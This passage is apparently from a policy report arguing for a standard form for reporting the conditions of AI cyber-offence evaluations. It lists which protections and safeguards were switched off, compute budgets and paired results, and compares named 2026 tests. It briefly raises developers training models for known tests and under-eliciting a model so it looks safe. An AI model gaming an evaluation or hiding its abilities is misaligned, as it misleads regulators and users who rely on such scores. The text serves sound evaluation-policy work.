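A rule that set the same test conditions for every developer would make scores easier to compare. It could require each developer to test its model against the same browser with its sandbox on, or the same network with a response team defending it. It would also settle disputes like the one between OpenAI and Irregular over what counts as "hardened".

But fixed conditions would soon be out of date. A rule passed in March 2026 might have required The Last Ones, but by the end of the year that test could no longer have distinguished between the best models. Developers might also train their models for a test they knew in advance. The drafters of the Code anticipated part of this problem and asked the Commission to review and update the Code regularly, for example every two years, but that would be much too slow for a cyber test.

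If governments leave the conditions open, a developer can pick ones that suit its conclusion. It can make a model look safe by doing little to draw out its abilities, or make it look impressive by choosing a weak target. A better rule would let testers choose the conditions but require them to report those conditions in a standard form.

### What a reporting standard should include

Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) wrote that no standards existed to ensure the quality of evaluations of general-purpose models. They proposed four criteria, three of which the Code now requires: internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. What is still missing is a common form that lets readers compare one cyber test with another. It would need to record

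- which of the target's mitigations were off, and whether anyone could respond to the attack;
- which of the model's safeguards were off;
- what access and other help the model had at the start;
- how much time, money and computing the testers allowed, and how many attempts;
- how they scored success and checked for cheating.

The compute limit belongs on the list because raising it changes both the capability that testers measure and how fast the best models appear to improve, according to a July 2026 AISI post. If a chart combines tests with different limits, readers could mistake the effect of a higher limit for faster progress.

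To judge how much each condition mattered, readers need paired results as well as a list of conditions. Testers produce paired results by running the same model on the same tasks and changing only one condition. The best-known tests of 2026 fall short of this standard in different ways.

| Test | Missing protections named? | Result with them restored? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Firefox 147 test | Yes | No |
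| ExploitGym | Yes | Yes, but only for tasks already solved |
| AISI's Zero Energy | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's browser test | No | Yes, for one exploit |

Cost is a poor reason to test only with the defences off. GPT-5.5 cost an average of about $34.55 per ExploitGym task, so repeating all 898 tasks with the defences on would cost roughly $31,000 if those runs cost the same. That is trivial for a large developer, but not for a university group testing seven models. Repeating every task would also remove the bias that comes from re-running only the solved ones.

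Repeating GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy with Credential Guard switched on would cost about $2,000 in tokens. If the model then succeeded in seven or fewer runs, the difference from its original 12 out of 12 would be statistically significant at the 5% level. The main obstacle is engineering, because Credential Guard didn't work well on AISI's virtual machines. A standard should therefore let testers do as AISI did and explain why they couldn't restore a protection.

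Some protections are also hard to test by simply comparing results with and without them. A human response team learns from each attack, so its tenth run against the same model would differ from its first. Testers would need new teams or new networks, which would cost far more.

Europe already requires something close to a paired result for a model's safeguards. Under the Code, a developer's report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk with the model fully elicited. These risks are estimates, so the developer doesn't have to publish two scores from the same test. A standard should require those scores too. It should also require testing by people who actively try to get past the safeguards, which the ExploitGym comparison did not include.

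Full disclosure could help attackers while users are still installing patches. Europe's solution is to send the details to the regulator and publish a summary, but the summary has to be good enough for authorities that don't get the full report. New Zealand's NCSC, for example, had to describe Mythos Preview largely in Anthropic's words. A developer can usually name the kind of protection that was off without naming the product, and can release the remaining details once most users have patched.
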